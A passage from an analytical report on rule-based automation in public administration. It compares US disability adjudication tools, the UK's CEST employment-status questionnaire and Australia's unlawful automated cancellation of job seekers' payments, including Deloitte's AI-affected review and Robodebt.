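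2. If the claimant has no severe medical impairment that will last long enough, it refuses the claim.
3. If the impairment is as severe as one on an official list of about 200, it accepts the claim.
4. If the claimant can still do their previous work, it refuses the claim.
5. If the claimant can do other work that exists in significant numbers, it refuses the claim. Otherwise it accepts.

Even specialists can make mistakes when restating rules like these. In their summary, Glaze and colleagues classify claimants who can't do their previous work as disabled at step 4, which would make step 5 pointless. This error does no harm in a book chapter, but if a programmer copied it into a rule base, the system would award benefits to everyone who couldn't return to their old job.

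State disability examiners make the initial decision. In the mid-2000s the SSA gave them eCAT, an electronic questionnaire that took them through the steps in the order policy required and recorded their answers. The agency built a similar tool, ACAT, for the Appeals Council, its last level of internal appeal. Council members had mapped the agency's policy into a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision. Before ACAT, the council's case analysts used various forms and wrote mostly free text, which may have made their work less consistent.

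Examiners using these tools still had to make difficult judgements, such as how far someone's back pain limited the work they could do. But the questionnaire, like the Australian veterans' system, made it harder to skip a required step.

ACAT also recorded why the council and the courts sent cases back. The office that supports the council used these records to identify the common errors in each hearing office. It concluded that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators had developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, gave the right answer. The office responded with targeted training and hundreds of changes to the procedural manual, including changes to unclear guidance that had caused errors. Colorado lacked the records needed for this kind of analysis.

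### What the SSA measured

The clearest figures concern speed. The Appeals Council's office completed 94 cases per staff member in the 2009 fiscal year, 146 in 2013 and 161 in 2017, a rise of about 70%. New staff became fully productive after five months instead of 18. However, the office also introduced numerical performance targets, reorganised the flow of cases and changed its training, so these figures don't show how much ACAT contributed. They also don't measure whether staff decided the cases correctly.

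A later tool, Insight, checks draft decisions for about 30 possible quality problems. For example, it can compare an age-related regulation cited in a draft with the claimant's date of birth. It combines fixed rules with machine learning and leaves the adjudicator to decide whether a warning matters. The British researchers sketched a similar arrangement in the 1980s, in which the clerk decides first and the program points out disagreements.

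The SSA tried Insight with volunteers in early 2017 and found no sign that it slowed processing. A large majority of those who answered a survey considered the feedback accurate and easy to interpret, though volunteers may have been more favourable than other staff. Later internal studies associated the tool with better work and faster processing, but Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited.

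They credit the progress to good data, clearer policy and staff who understood both adjudication and technology. Lawyers with backgrounds in subjects such as statistics and computer science decided cases while working on the tools, so they could tell when a rule made no sense in practice. Glaze, an SSA lawyer with an interest in computing, proposed Insight himself in 2015.

This explanation is plausible, and the contrast with Colorado supports it. People who decided appeals worked out the council's decision tree, while Colorado's programmers often had to interpret policy they didn't know well. The SSA also clarified some of its policies before developing software that depended on them.

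But the SSA had an easier task in some ways. It already had a five-step process under one national law, whereas Colorado was replacing six systems for several programmes under both federal and state law. The SSA could also introduce its tools gradually, without putting anyone's food or medicine at immediate risk. It's also unclear how many errors the council's tree contained, because no one seems to have published a check of the 2,000 decision types against the law.

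Much of the favourable evidence also comes from people who were involved. According to the chapter's notes, Glaze created Insight, and another author, Gerald Ray, led many of the initiatives the chapter describes. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015), an earlier account that Ray co-wrote, reports significant improvements in quality and consistency. Glaze and Ray are well placed to describe how the tools came about, but an independent comparison of similar cases decided with and without the tools would be much stronger evidence of how much they improved decisions.

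## The United Kingdom's online test of employment status for tax

In March 2017 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), released Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST), a free, rule-based online questionnaire that tells hirers and workers whether a particular job counts as employment for tax purposes. Anyone could use it, whereas the Social Security Administration built its tools for professionals who decide disability claims.

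Employment is usually taxed more than self-employment, and some contractors reduce their tax further by working through their own company. Under the IR35 rules, introduced in 2000, such a contractor pays roughly the same tax as an employee if they are really working as an employee. The contractor's company originally had to decide whether IR35 applied. In 2016 HMRC estimated that only 10% of these companies were applying the rules correctly, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the implementation of IR35 tax reforms* (2022). From April 2017 the government made public bodies decide instead, and in 2021 it extended this duty to medium and large organisations in the private and charity sectors. A hirer that wrongly treats a contractor as self-employed can owe the unpaid tax.

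CEST replaced a rule-based questionnaire, the Employment Status Indicator, and cost £610,000 to build. It is an expert system, although it is not called one. HMRC publishes CEST's decision logic, a set of tables that link combinations of answers to results, so critics can study the rules directly, which claimants in Colorado could not do.

### One care worker's answers

*Help with employment status*, a guide from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), works through the case of Amira, an invented care worker. Mr Brown, who is disabled, has hired her with money from the council. She has trained in how to start a business, has her own insurance and considers herself self-employed in some of her other work.

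| CEST asks about | Amira's situation |
|---|---|
| Contract | Mr Brown has agreed to her terms verbally |
| Office | She is not a company director, treasurer or other "office holder" |
| Substitutes | She can't send someone else to do her work |
| Control | Mr Brown can change her duties; they agree her hours; some work must be at his house; she follows care plans and safeguarding rules |
| Financial risk | She gets an hourly rate, supplies only minor equipment and wouldn't have to redo poor work at her own cost |
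| Involvement | She has no staff benefits or managerial duties |
| Other work | She can work for other clients, and does |

The likely result is "Employed for tax purposes", because she does the work personally, under some control and with little financial risk. Mr Brown should then deduct tax from her wages.

Amira could easily get a different result by misunderstanding a question. When she can't come, Mr Brown's daughter sometimes steps in. Amira might count the daughter as a substitute and answer that Mr Brown has no right to reject one. LITRG warns that this answer can wrongly tip the result towards self-employment. The question is about whether Amira can send a worker she chooses. *ESM11045*, a page in HMRC's published manual, explains that a hirer has the right to refuse a substitute if the contract says the worker will do the job and doesn't mention substitutes.

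The safeguarding rules are harder to assess. LITRG treats them as part of the control over Amira. But HMRC's *ESM11070* tells users to ignore control by a regulator unless the hirer is the regulator. It adds that a hirer responsible for making sure the worker meets the regulator's standards probably does have control, so Amira would have to know whether Mr Brown has that responsibility. CEST combines her answers reliably, but it leaves much of the legal judgement to her, as the British nationality program did when it asked whether Peter's father had the right of abode.

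CEST has six possible results, three for people who work through a company and three for people hired directly. One result in each group is "unable to make a determination". HMRC figures reported by the law firm Clarkslegal show that CEST produced 975,416 results on IR35 in the year to November 2020. Of these, 52% were outside the rules, 29% were inside, and 19% were undetermined.

HMRC intends the tool for straightforward cases, so declining the others is sensible. The British pension forecast system did something similar with people who had worked abroad, but it passed its difficult cases to a trained official. CEST leaves the decision to the hirer, who can use HMRC's manual and helpline or pay for advice.

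### Why the law is hard to put into a questionnaire

No statute defines employment for tax purposes. Courts start from a 1968 case that set three conditions. The worker must agree to do the work personally in return for pay, the hirer must have enough control, and the rest of the contract must be consistent with employment. The first two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A tribunal must also weigh all the circumstances, and a detail that is decisive in one case may hardly matter in another. The First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Professional Game Match Officials Ltd v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026) quotes a 1990s judge who wrote that this is "not a mechanical exercise of running through items on a check list".

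A program could imitate some of this weighing, since a table can give a separate result for every combination of answers. The harder problem is that the designers have to choose the questions in advance and may not ask about the fact that matters.

The 2026 ruling concerned part-time football referees and about £584,000 of tax for 2014–16. In 2018 and 2020, two tribunals found for the company that engaged them. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court then found against it on the first two conditions, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for the overall weighing. In May 2026 the First-tier Tribunal decided that the referees were self-employed. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that they could, without penalty, turn down any match or withdraw from one they had accepted until they arrived at the ground. The company's control mostly consisted of enforcing the Football Association's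 rules. For most of the referees the work was a serious hobby, and they earned their living elsewhere.

CEST has no obvious place for the first of these points. Lawyers call the hirer's duty to pay and the worker's duty to work "mutuality of obligation". CEST asks only whether a contract exists, and HMRC's *ESM11036* states that the answer doesn't affect the result. Yet the Supreme Court held that the nature and extent of these obligations count in the final weighing, and HMRC accepts this elsewhere in its manual. LITRG's guide warns workers like Amira not to confuse freedom to choose jobs with freedom while doing them. This is good advice for the questions on control, but the following month the tribunal gave weight to the freedom to choose jobs.

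Lewis Silkin thinks the case exposes a potential flaw in CEST, which effectively treats mutuality plus control as employment. Dave Chaplin, who runs IR35 Shield, which sells a rival service, complains instead that CEST returns an indeterminate result on the referees' facts, according to *HMRC concedes defeat on referees as decade-long IR35 fight ends* (Young, 2026). If he is right, Lewis Silkin's criticism is a little too strong, because the tool did not conclude that the referees were employees. "Unable to determine" seems a reasonable response to facts that divided the courts for eight years, although Chaplin points out that the judge did not consider the case finely balanced.

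### Twenty-four cases, two scores

HMRC's *CEST tool tested against tax cases* (2018) lists 24 decided cases against which HMRC had tested the tool, and reports that CEST agreed with the final outcome in 22. In the other two, CEST classed the worker as employed but the tribunal found them self-employed. HMRC said that the judge in one had called the case finely balanced, that the other decision had surprised commentators, and that it would expect to contest similar cases in future.

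The list also gives the old Employment Status Indicator's results for 22 of the cases. They all match CEST's, including the two that disagree with the tribunals. On these cases at least, the new tool was no more accurate than the one it replaced.

ContractorCalculator, a website also run by Chaplin, re-ran the 24 cases with the help of employment status lawyers. Its page *CEST exposed as hopelessly unreliable using HMRC's own test data* reported in August 2018 that CEST was fully correct in only 14 cases, wrong in seven, and right for the wrong reasons in three. The same page advertises IR35 Shield, so its publisher stood to gain from finding the free tool unreliable.

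Part of the gap comes from a stricter standard. When only results count, ContractorCalculator gives CEST 17 out of 24 and HMRC gives it 22, so they disagree about five cases. A coin flip, which Chaplin compared CEST to, would get 17 or more right only about 3% of the time. A better comparison is a program that always answers "self-employed", which would have got 15 right because the taxpayers won 15 of the cases. On Chaplin's count, CEST got only two more right.

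Neither side made its score easy to check. ContractorCalculator wrote 690 pages of documentation, but the sample it offered with its announcement covered only the two cases that HMRC had already conceded. HMRC had less to show. It told the trade magazine Computer Weekly that it had records only of the final results, not of how its testers had answered each question. This is a serious gap because the answers determine the result, and a tester who knows how a case ended can interpret an unclear question in the way that produces the same outcome.

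Even a perfect score would have been limited evidence that CEST was accurate, because HMRC had used decided cases while developing it, so agreement with them wasn't an independent test. A poor score wouldn't show that CEST gets ordinary jobs wrong, since cases that reach a tribunal tend to be the hard ones.

HMRC has continued to say that officials and outside experts test CEST rigorously. HMRC's *Enhancement to the Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST) Technical Testing* describes its most informative reply, a new round of tests for an updated version in 2019. The tests included five recent cases that HMRC had lost. CEST gave the same answer as the tribunal in all five when testers entered the facts as the judge had found them, but the opposite answer in all five when they entered the facts as HMRC had seen them before the hearing.

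HMRC took this as evidence that the tool was sound and that it had lost the cases because of new evidence or because the judges weighed the facts differently. The tool does seem sound, as far as five cases can show. But HMRC wrote the questions, and its own view of the facts still produced the wrong result each time, which suggests that other users will find the questions difficult too. Testers also ran 60 cases from HMRC's compliance teams. In two of them, CEST gave "self-employed" on the taxpayer's reading of a section and "employed" on HMRC's reading.

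### The £263 million

The full version of CEST became available only a month before public bodies had to start applying the new rules. The National Audit Office reported that these bodies' accounts for 2020–21 included £263 million in additional tax paid, owed or expected because they had failed to administer the reform correctly. The Department for Work and Pensions had the largest share, at £87.9 million, followed by the Ministry of Justice group at £72 million.

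The figure covers every kind of mistake in applying the reform, although critics sometimes attribute such sums to trust in CEST. There seems to be no published breakdown. HMRC found in every case that the departments had not taken reasonable care, including when they answered CEST's questions. No department challenged this in court, and HMRC had not explained in advance how it would interpret reasonable care under the new rules.

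One of the two most common errors shows how hard it is to divide the blame. The original CEST asked whether the hiring manager would "ever reject" a suitably skilled and security-cleared substitute. A manager who had never refused one, and never expected to, might honestly say no. HMRC wanted a different answer if the contract gave the department a right to refuse, even one it would never use. Managers often didn't know what the contract said. If the worker also had to pay the substitute, the mistaken answer was enough for CEST to return "self-employed".

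HMRC counted this as the user's error. But when several departments misread the same question in the same way, the question is probably also at fault. HMRC changed some of the wording in 2019, and CEST now asks directly whether the client has the right to reject a substitute. The other common error was overestimating the contractor's financial risk.

Several later bills have less to do with the questionnaire. In 2026 the Home Office set aside £80.7 million. The compliance firm CoComply traced this to contracts the department had treated as outsourced services when it was really hiring people, according to The Global Recruiter's *Home Office Sets Aside £80.7m For IR35 failings* (2026). If that's right, the department may not have realised it had to assess these workers at all, and better questions in CEST wouldn't have helped.

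The Cabinet Office's liability of £38.5 million is harder to classify because it's unclear how far CEST contributed. *Cabinet Office sets aside £38.5m for IR35 bill after HMRC ruling* (Ingham, 2026) reports that HMRC found the department's past processes inadequate, after the department had stated in its accounts for years that it had applied the rules with care.

### What changed in April 2025

In March 2019 Jim Harra, then HMRC's deputy chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that the tax authority continually updated CEST as courts and tribunals made new decisions. After an update that November, the tool's decision logic stayed the same for more than five years. HMRC first rejected claims that the tool was out of date, but later confirmed to Computer Weekly that the decision logic hadn't changed. It had also deleted the published code by mistake, and the restored version lacked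 the history of earlier changes.

HMRC didn't necessarily neglect CEST by leaving its logic unchanged. A new judgment requires a change only if it means that some of CEST's results should be different, and HMRC believed that the courts had confirmed its general approach. Outsiders could judge this if HMRC ran CEST on the facts of each new judgment and published every answer it entered. That would also have prevented much of the argument over the 24 cases.

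HMRC revised the tool on 30 April 2025. It rewrote questions and guidance, and replaced a disclaimer about mutuality of obligation with the question about whether a contract exists. HMRC said there was "no change to underlying technical principles". In *Updated HMRC’s Check Employment Status for Tax (‘CEST’) tool* (2025), the accountancy firm HaysMac said it was disappointed that the revision left out the changes many people wanted after recent cases.

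The referees' ruling came a year later, and HMRC announced in June 2026 that it would not appeal. It maintains that the litigation confirmed its longstanding approach. A First-tier Tribunal decision doesn't bind other tribunals, but the Supreme Court's guidance on weighing mutual obligations does, so there is a good case for adding a question about them to the test. The government could instead simplify the law. It had promised a consultation on employment status, initially expected by the end of 2025, but had not delivered it when ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, published *Referees found to be self-employed in long-running tax case* (2026).

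Computer Weekly's *IR35* reports that use of the tool has fallen by 73% since 2021–22 and that about 20% of users still get no determination. Some of the fall may reflect the rush of assessments when the rules began to apply in the private sector in 2021.

### Who pays when official advice is wrong

Any agency that automates advice has to decide who bears the cost of a wrong answer, including agencies that now offer chatbots for tax or business questions. HMRC has made an unusually clear commitment. According to HMRC's *Check employment status for tax (CEST)*, it will stand by all results as long as the information remains accurate and follows its guidance. The promise doesn't cover arrangements contrived to get a particular result. For contractors who work through their own company, the costs fall roughly like this:

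| What happened | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|
| The answers were right, but CEST wrongly put the job outside IR35 | HMRC, which has promised to stand by the result |
| The answers were right, but CEST wrongly put the job inside IR35 | The worker, who pays too much tax unless they can get it back |
| HMRC considers the answers wrong | The hirer |
| CEST was unable to decide and the hirer then decided wrongly | The hirer |

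The promise is valuable when HMRC's tables are at fault, but most of the known disputes are about users' answers. Because those answers must follow HMRC's guidance, HMRC at first decides whether the promise applies, based on its own reading of the question. In the five cases that HMRC lost, it would presumably have considered the contractors' answers inaccurate until a judge accepted their version of the facts. CEST also keeps no record of what people enter, so a user who hasn't saved a copy may be unable to prove what result it gave.

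HMRC's promise to stand by CEST's result does not help a worker whom the tool wrongly classes as employed. After the 2017 reform, these workers could complain to the hirer or try to reclaim the tax, but they had no clear legal route to appeal the hirer's decision. A more formal process for disputes with the hirer began in 2021. Some people told the National Audit Office that public bodies were treating too many contractors as employees out of caution, but the office found no clear evidence of how often this happened.

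CEST is voluntary, but businesses can also have a reason to follow a result they think is legally wrong. According to Tax Journal, since 2022 HMRC has treated a definite CEST result based on accurate information as its known position under rules on uncertain tax treatment. A large business that takes the opposite view must notify HMRC, which makes a challenge more likely.

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has a comparable service called the Interactive Tax Assistant. It asks taxpayers a series of questions and tells them, for example, whether they can deduct an expense. The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined it in *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020). They use "simplexity" for official explanations that present complicated law as simple without simplifying the law itself. Tax booklets have long done this, but Blank and Osofsky argue that simplexity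 is more powerful in an automated tool, because the answer is personal, immediate and free of qualifications. The answer can depart from the law in either direction, so some taxpayers claim too much and others miss out on a deduction.

CEST's treatment of mutuality also looks like simplexity, since it reduces the issue to whether there is a contract, even though the referees' case on mutuality went to the Supreme Court. But CEST makes its limits clearer in one respect, because it gives no answer about a fifth of the time.

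The IRS makes no general promise to stand by its assistant's answers. A taxpayer who relies on a wrong answer still owes the tax and can't cite the answer in court as legal authority. American law is generally strict with people who rely on wrong official advice. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), officials gave a retired Navy welder out-of-date information about how much he could earn while receiving disability payments. He earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court refused to order the payments because Congress hadn't authorised them.

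This strictness prevents officials from changing a statute by misdescribing it, but it means that the people least able to detect a mistake bear the loss. Blank and Osofsky similarly argue in *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (2022) that wealthier taxpayers have advisers who work from the formal law, while everyone else depends on simplified explanations that don't bind the government. HMRC's promise is fairer because the agency bears the loss from some errors in its own rules, which gives it a reason to find them. If Amira misread the question about substitutes, the promise would not help Mr Brown, who could still owe the tax.

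## Australian job seekers: the law changed and the system did not

In April 2022 Australia's Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the statute on penalties for job seekers, but the penalty system at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) went on cancelling people's payments as if cancellation were still mandatory. HMRC could at least argue that no court ruling had made CEST's tables wrong. DEWR had no such defence, because the statute itself had changed.

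The system runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018. People on unemployment benefits must complete tasks such as job searches and appointments. Outside organisations called providers set most of these tasks and can record a demerit when someone misses one without a valid reason. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check that the tasks are suitable. After five, Services Australia, which pays the benefit, makes its own assessment. If it finds the person capable of the tasks, they enter the Penalty Zone. There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the person loses the payment altogether and must wait four weeks and apply again.

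### One word in section 42AF(2)

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) gives the wording of the law before and after the change. Leaving out the smaller penalties, the old rule was roughly this:

```
cancel the payment
    if the person has persistently failed to meet obligations
    and the person has no reasonable excuse for the latest failure
```

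From 8 April 2022 it was:

```
cancel the payment
    if the person has persistently failed to meet obligations
    and the person has no reasonable excuse for the latest failure
    and the officer decides that cancelling is the right response
```

The extra condition gives the officer discretion, like the hardship provision in the heating allowance. According to the government's explanatory memorandum for the bill, an officer could decide against a penalty that would have no practical effect or was otherwise inappropriate. For example, someone might miss a morning appointment but turn up later the same day.

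Before the law changed in April 2022, an officer at this stage only had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the officer recorded the failure and the computer immediately cancelled the payment. This design was sensible because the law left nothing else to decide. After the change, the officer should also have considered whether to cancel the payment, but recording the failure still triggered the cancellation. Officers didn't consider whether to cancel on their own initiative either. Both agencies told the Ombudsman that they had not changed their procedures or the automated system.

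Another section of the same Act lets DEWR's secretary, who heads the department, use computer programs to make decisions. The cancellations were unlawful because nobody exercised the discretion, not because they were automated. There were 985 cancellations under this section, affecting 964 people, before DEWR paused them on 4 July 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but about 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness, which an officer could have taken into account.

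DEWR decided to compensate only those of the 964 people who would have kept their payments if an officer had applied the discretion lawfully. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of them, or 68%. This suggests that applying the discretion lawfully would have changed the result in most cases, although DEWR's reviewers may have given people the benefit of the doubt.

### How the agencies missed the change

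DEWR's policy team instructed its legal team on the amendment. The policy team thought the lawyers understood how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood the implications of the new wording. So the policy team didn't explain the automation, and the lawyers didn't ask about it. DEWR later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

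DEWR also believed the amendment only reflected existing practice. Officers sometimes accepted an excuse shortly after a cancellation and immediately restored the payment, and the new wording was partly meant to support this. The explanatory memorandum said no process changes were expected. But Parliament enacted a much broader power than that practice required.

In April 2021 Services Australia saw a draft of the bill, asked for more detail about the removal of the word "must", and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met on 27 April. DEWR then wrote that the bill was intended to support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and it could not show the Ombudsman how it had reached its conclusion. As with Edge, one agency set the policy and another made the payments,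 which made it easier for each to rely on the other.

The Ombudsman accepts that both agencies were working quickly and that this change was a small part of a large bill. The belief that nothing would change probably did more harm than the misunderstanding between the two teams, because it gave everyone a reason not to check the system. Even a lawyer who knew how the automation worked might have read the explanatory memorandum and left the system as it was.

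### What the checks tested

Neither agency lacked quality checks. The Ombudsman's fourth finding explains why those checks didn't reveal the problem, or would have been unlikely to.

| Check | What staff examined | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| DEWR's tests before software releases | Whether the software followed its business rules | DEWR couldn't show that these tests also compared the system with the law |
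| DEWR's reviews of demerits and compliance histories | Whether individual decisions were appropriate | They focused on the decisions, not on the system that carried them out |
| Services Australia's quality checks | Whether law and policy supported decisions | Staff assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful |
| Services Australia's team for serious incidents | Cases with a significant adverse outcome | A cancellation wouldn't have looked like poor administration |
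| Case studies that Services Australia supplied to DEWR on request | How officers applied penalties | Both agencies shared the same mistaken assumption |

Business rules are an organisation's own statement of what its software should do. If they still treated cancellation as automatic, software that cancelled automatically would pass the test. The Services Australia check seems stronger because it was supposed to compare decisions with legislation, but a checker who believes that an unexcused failure must lead to cancellation will approve every cancellation that follows one.

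Suppose a tester in 2018 had written a case about someone who had a third failure and no reasonable excuse, but came in later that day. The correct result then was cancellation. The program would still have passed this test after April 2022, because the expected answer was out of date in the same way as the program. The expert-written test cases that Citron recommended for Colorado would therefore have caught this error only if someone had rechecked the statute and updated the expected answers.

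The small number of cases probably also made the error harder to notice. There were about 36 cancellations a month among some 640,000 people with obligations to meet. According to the records, each person affected had repeatedly failed to meet those obligations, so losing the payment looked like the normal result. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also found that Services Australia didn't explain penalty decisions well enough in writing, so the people affected were unlikely to spot the error themselves.

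### The slow pause and 45 further cancellations

External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice on it, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wasn't sure that DEWR should have stopped in September, but thought the department knew enough to act once it had the draft. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly, roughly 350 came after the lawyers first raised the problem and more than 100 after the draft advice.

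On 24 September 2024 DEWR also paused cancellations under section 42AM, which apply when people whose payments are suspended don't get back in touch with employment services within four weeks of being told to. The system still cancelled 45 people's payments under that section between October and December. These people are separate from the 964, whose payments were cancelled under a different section.

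The agencies were also slow to change their letters and guidance, and they carried out the secretary's own decision little better than they had Parliament's. In February 2025, seven months after the first pause, Services Australia was still warning a job seeker that another failure could lead to cancellation. DEWR doesn't seem to have updated its guidelines for providers until June.

### Deloitte's review of the system

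In December 2024, DEWR commissioned the Australian arm of the consultancy Deloitte to review the whole framework. In *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Deloitte concluded that it couldn't give assurance that the system reliably followed the law and policy. The main reason was that nobody could trace the statute through the department's policy and business rules to the code.

The reviewers tried to check for themselves whether 368 business rules had a clear basis in law or policy and worked as specified. They judged that 83 (23%) met this standard, 192 (52%) met it only partly, and 62 (17%) didn't meet it. For the other 31 (8%), they found no evidence either way. A rule could fail because the reviewers couldn't find it in the code, and Deloitte warned that the missing documentation made the classification subjective, so the results don't show that three-quarters of the rules harmed claimants.

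One internal document listed 41 key decisions in the process. A computer program made 30 of them alone and strongly influenced seven more, and people made the other four mainly by hand. Yet officials kept referring the reviewers to documents that described human checks before a penalty. As late as May 2025, some senior officials responsible for the programme didn't know that the system worked differently.

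Programmers had often written changes directly into the code instead of using the part of the system designed to hold rules. In one case, a fix for earlier faults introduced a new one that wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. Staff who needed to explain a decision had to reconstruct it from the code and records, whereas an early expert system could have displayed the rules it had used.

Deloitte recommended a register that links each rule to its legal source. Bench-Capon made a similar argument in the 1980s for rule bases that mirror the statute. Anyone who looked up section 42AF(2) in such a register would have found the automatic cancellation, but staff who believed the amendment changed nothing had little reason to look. The register would have helped only if every amendment to a listed section had required someone to review the linked rules, even if the policy team expected no change.

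The review was more favourable about the error rate. Deloitte counted 1,326 people affected by known IT faults over five years and put the detected error rate below 0.01%, compared with 5% to 6.5% for people processing data manually. It argued that such a low error rate didn't justify suspending the whole framework.

That comparison is weak because Deloitte seems to have counted each person in each month as a separate case, although most of them faced no penalty. Its total also includes only faults that someone had found. It leaves out the 964 people affected by cancellations under section 42AF(2), because those cancellations weren't classed as an IT fault. The agencies failed to apply the law in any cancellation under that section for more than two years.

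Deloitte also wrote that two of the faults went undetected for more than five years. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, DEWR's IT staff had identified the first one in April 2020, but DEWR didn't release a fix until 2023. If so, part of the problem was that the department acted slowly on what its own staff had found.

The review itself contained mistakes that came from language models. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said that its staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete citations. They reviewed the output but missed some errors. A critic quoted in Newsday said that the report contained a made-up quotation from a judge. He considered this more serious than the false references because the government was relying on the report for its legal compliance. In a letter of apology to DEWR, Deloitte accepted that its staff had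 not followed appropriate review processes.

Deloitte issued a corrected version in September 2025 and said that the errors didn't affect its findings. That is believable for the central finding, since the Ombudsman had separately shown that the system didn't match the law. The counts of business rules call for a little more caution, because the reviewers had also used a language model, with DEWR's consent, to help compare the code with its requirements, and it's unclear how far the counts depended on it.

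### Robodebt

Deloitte had wrongly summarised Deanna Amato's challenge to Robodebt, an earlier scheme that used tax records to claim back supposed overpayments of benefit. Centrelink spread a person's income evenly over a period, although benefit depended on what they had earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then nothing while on benefit would be treated as earning $1,000 every fortnight, and would seem to have hidden income while unemployed. In November 2019 the Federal Court made orders, agreed by both sides, which recognised that averaged tax data alone couldn't establish that Amato owed a debt, as Deloitte explains in the corrected version.

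Robodebt's method was unlawful from the start, so even perfect updates after every change in the law would not have stopped it from claiming debts without adequate evidence. Someone needed to compare the method with the law before launch and reject it. The automatic cancellation of job seekers' payments, by contrast, matched the statute until April 2022, and the agencies could have kept it lawful by adding the officer's decision.

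### Compensation and missing information

By December 2025, 604 of the 964 people had received a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each, roughly four weeks of benefit. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the process neither fair nor reasonable. People whom DEWR initially refused, or who had lost more than the benefit itself, had to find evidence from up to three years earlier because of the agencies' mistake. DEWR's first letter didn't tell them when the cancellation had happened.

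The same investigation found that providers gave Services Australia so little background that the result of an assessment often depended on how well people could explain their circumstances to a stranger. From July to September 2024, 61% of decisions that someone was not capable of meeting their obligations were due to newly disclosed information. An officer using the discretion over whether to cancel a payment would need the same sort of information, so adding that decision to the screen will achieve much less if the file doesn't show, for example, that the person is homeless.

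DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it (*Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report*, 2025). The government then announced $44 million to fix known faults and, largely, to pay for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). Since October 2026, DEWR has also invited people who are likely to be eligible for compensation to claim it, and they can claim for non-financial losses too.

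### The partial restart

Two of the paused powers came back on 26 October 2026. DEWR can again suspend payments to people who refuse work, and cancellations under section 42AM for failing to reconnect have resumed. DEWR expects to restart the remaining powers in early 2027, including cancellations under section 42AF(2), so the discretion that Parliament created in 2022 still isn't in use.

In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026), the department's secretary argues for restarting the framework because DEWR has a duty to administer the law that Parliament enacted. He promised to resume each power only once he was satisfied that the decisions and the software would comply with that law. The powers to reduce or cancel payments for repeated failures would stay paused until people were properly involved in the decisions. DEWR and Services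 Australia have also agreed a protocol on who does what when legislation changes, which directly addresses the 2021 failure.

Five advocacy groups on DEWR's own reference group for the framework objected in a statement published by the Antipoverty Centre (2026), *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*. They said the department hadn't adequately shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions, and they questioned the lawfulness of payment suspensions, which had continued throughout the reviews. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) added in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that the restored powers allow cancellation without human oversight.

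These groups want the government to abolish the framework, so better software wouldn't satisfy them. But their request for evidence is reasonable, especially as the restart brings back the power that had affected far more people. They say the agencies cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the returning rules in one year before the pause. One member, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. That estimate is the advocacy group's own, and the Ombudsman's finding of unlawfulness covers only the 964. However, DEWR found in September 2024 that the system was counting the four weeks under section 42AM from the wrong notice, so people lost two days. DEWR could answer part of the criticism by publishing its test cases for these rules, with the legal source of each expected answer.

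### The Digital Protections Framework

The 2022 Act also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, binding safeguards for technology in employment services. It must cover natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. Some accounts give the impression that the framework already applies. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, for example, describes its requirements in the present tense in one passage, and DEWR told him that many of the protections already existed.

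The framework is not in force. DEWR consulted on a draft from 31 August to 28 September 2026 and aims to start it in 2027. After the October restart, the department was still considering the responses. It had prepared an earlier version in 2022 and 2023 but postponed it after the royal commission on Robodebt, so that it would fit with planned rules for the whole government. The Ombudsman replied that the secretary could have issued the safeguards and revised them later.

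He also thinks that building these safeguards into DEWR's processes could have reduced the risk of the cancellation error. That is plausible, but DEWR had described the earlier draft as a way to put existing protections into law, so that draft might have required little more than the tests that had already missed the error. The new draft sets out principles and comes with a public register that DEWR would update every year. The register would be much more useful if it recorded when someone last compared each automated decision with the current statute.

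## What rule-based systems did to officers' skill and judgement

The program that cancelled job seekers' payments after April 2022 did not require officers to judge whether cancellation was right, so letting the cancellations go ahead doesn't show that officers trusted it blindly. People who worry about automation in government tend to treat three different effects on judgement as one, but each needs its own evidence.

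The invented heating allowance shows how they differ. Suppose the system proposes £250 for Joan, and the officer approves it although a letter on her file says that Dennis is only a lodger. This is over-reliance, because the officer knows the rule and would probably have reached £400 without the system. Now suppose the officer has approved the system's figures for ten years and can no longer work out an allowance from the statute. This is deskilling, and it can happen even if every figure was right. Or suppose a programmer decided that any two adults at the same address count as partners. The programmer has then already made the judgement about Dennis, even if the officer is alert and well trained.

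### Accepting wrong answers

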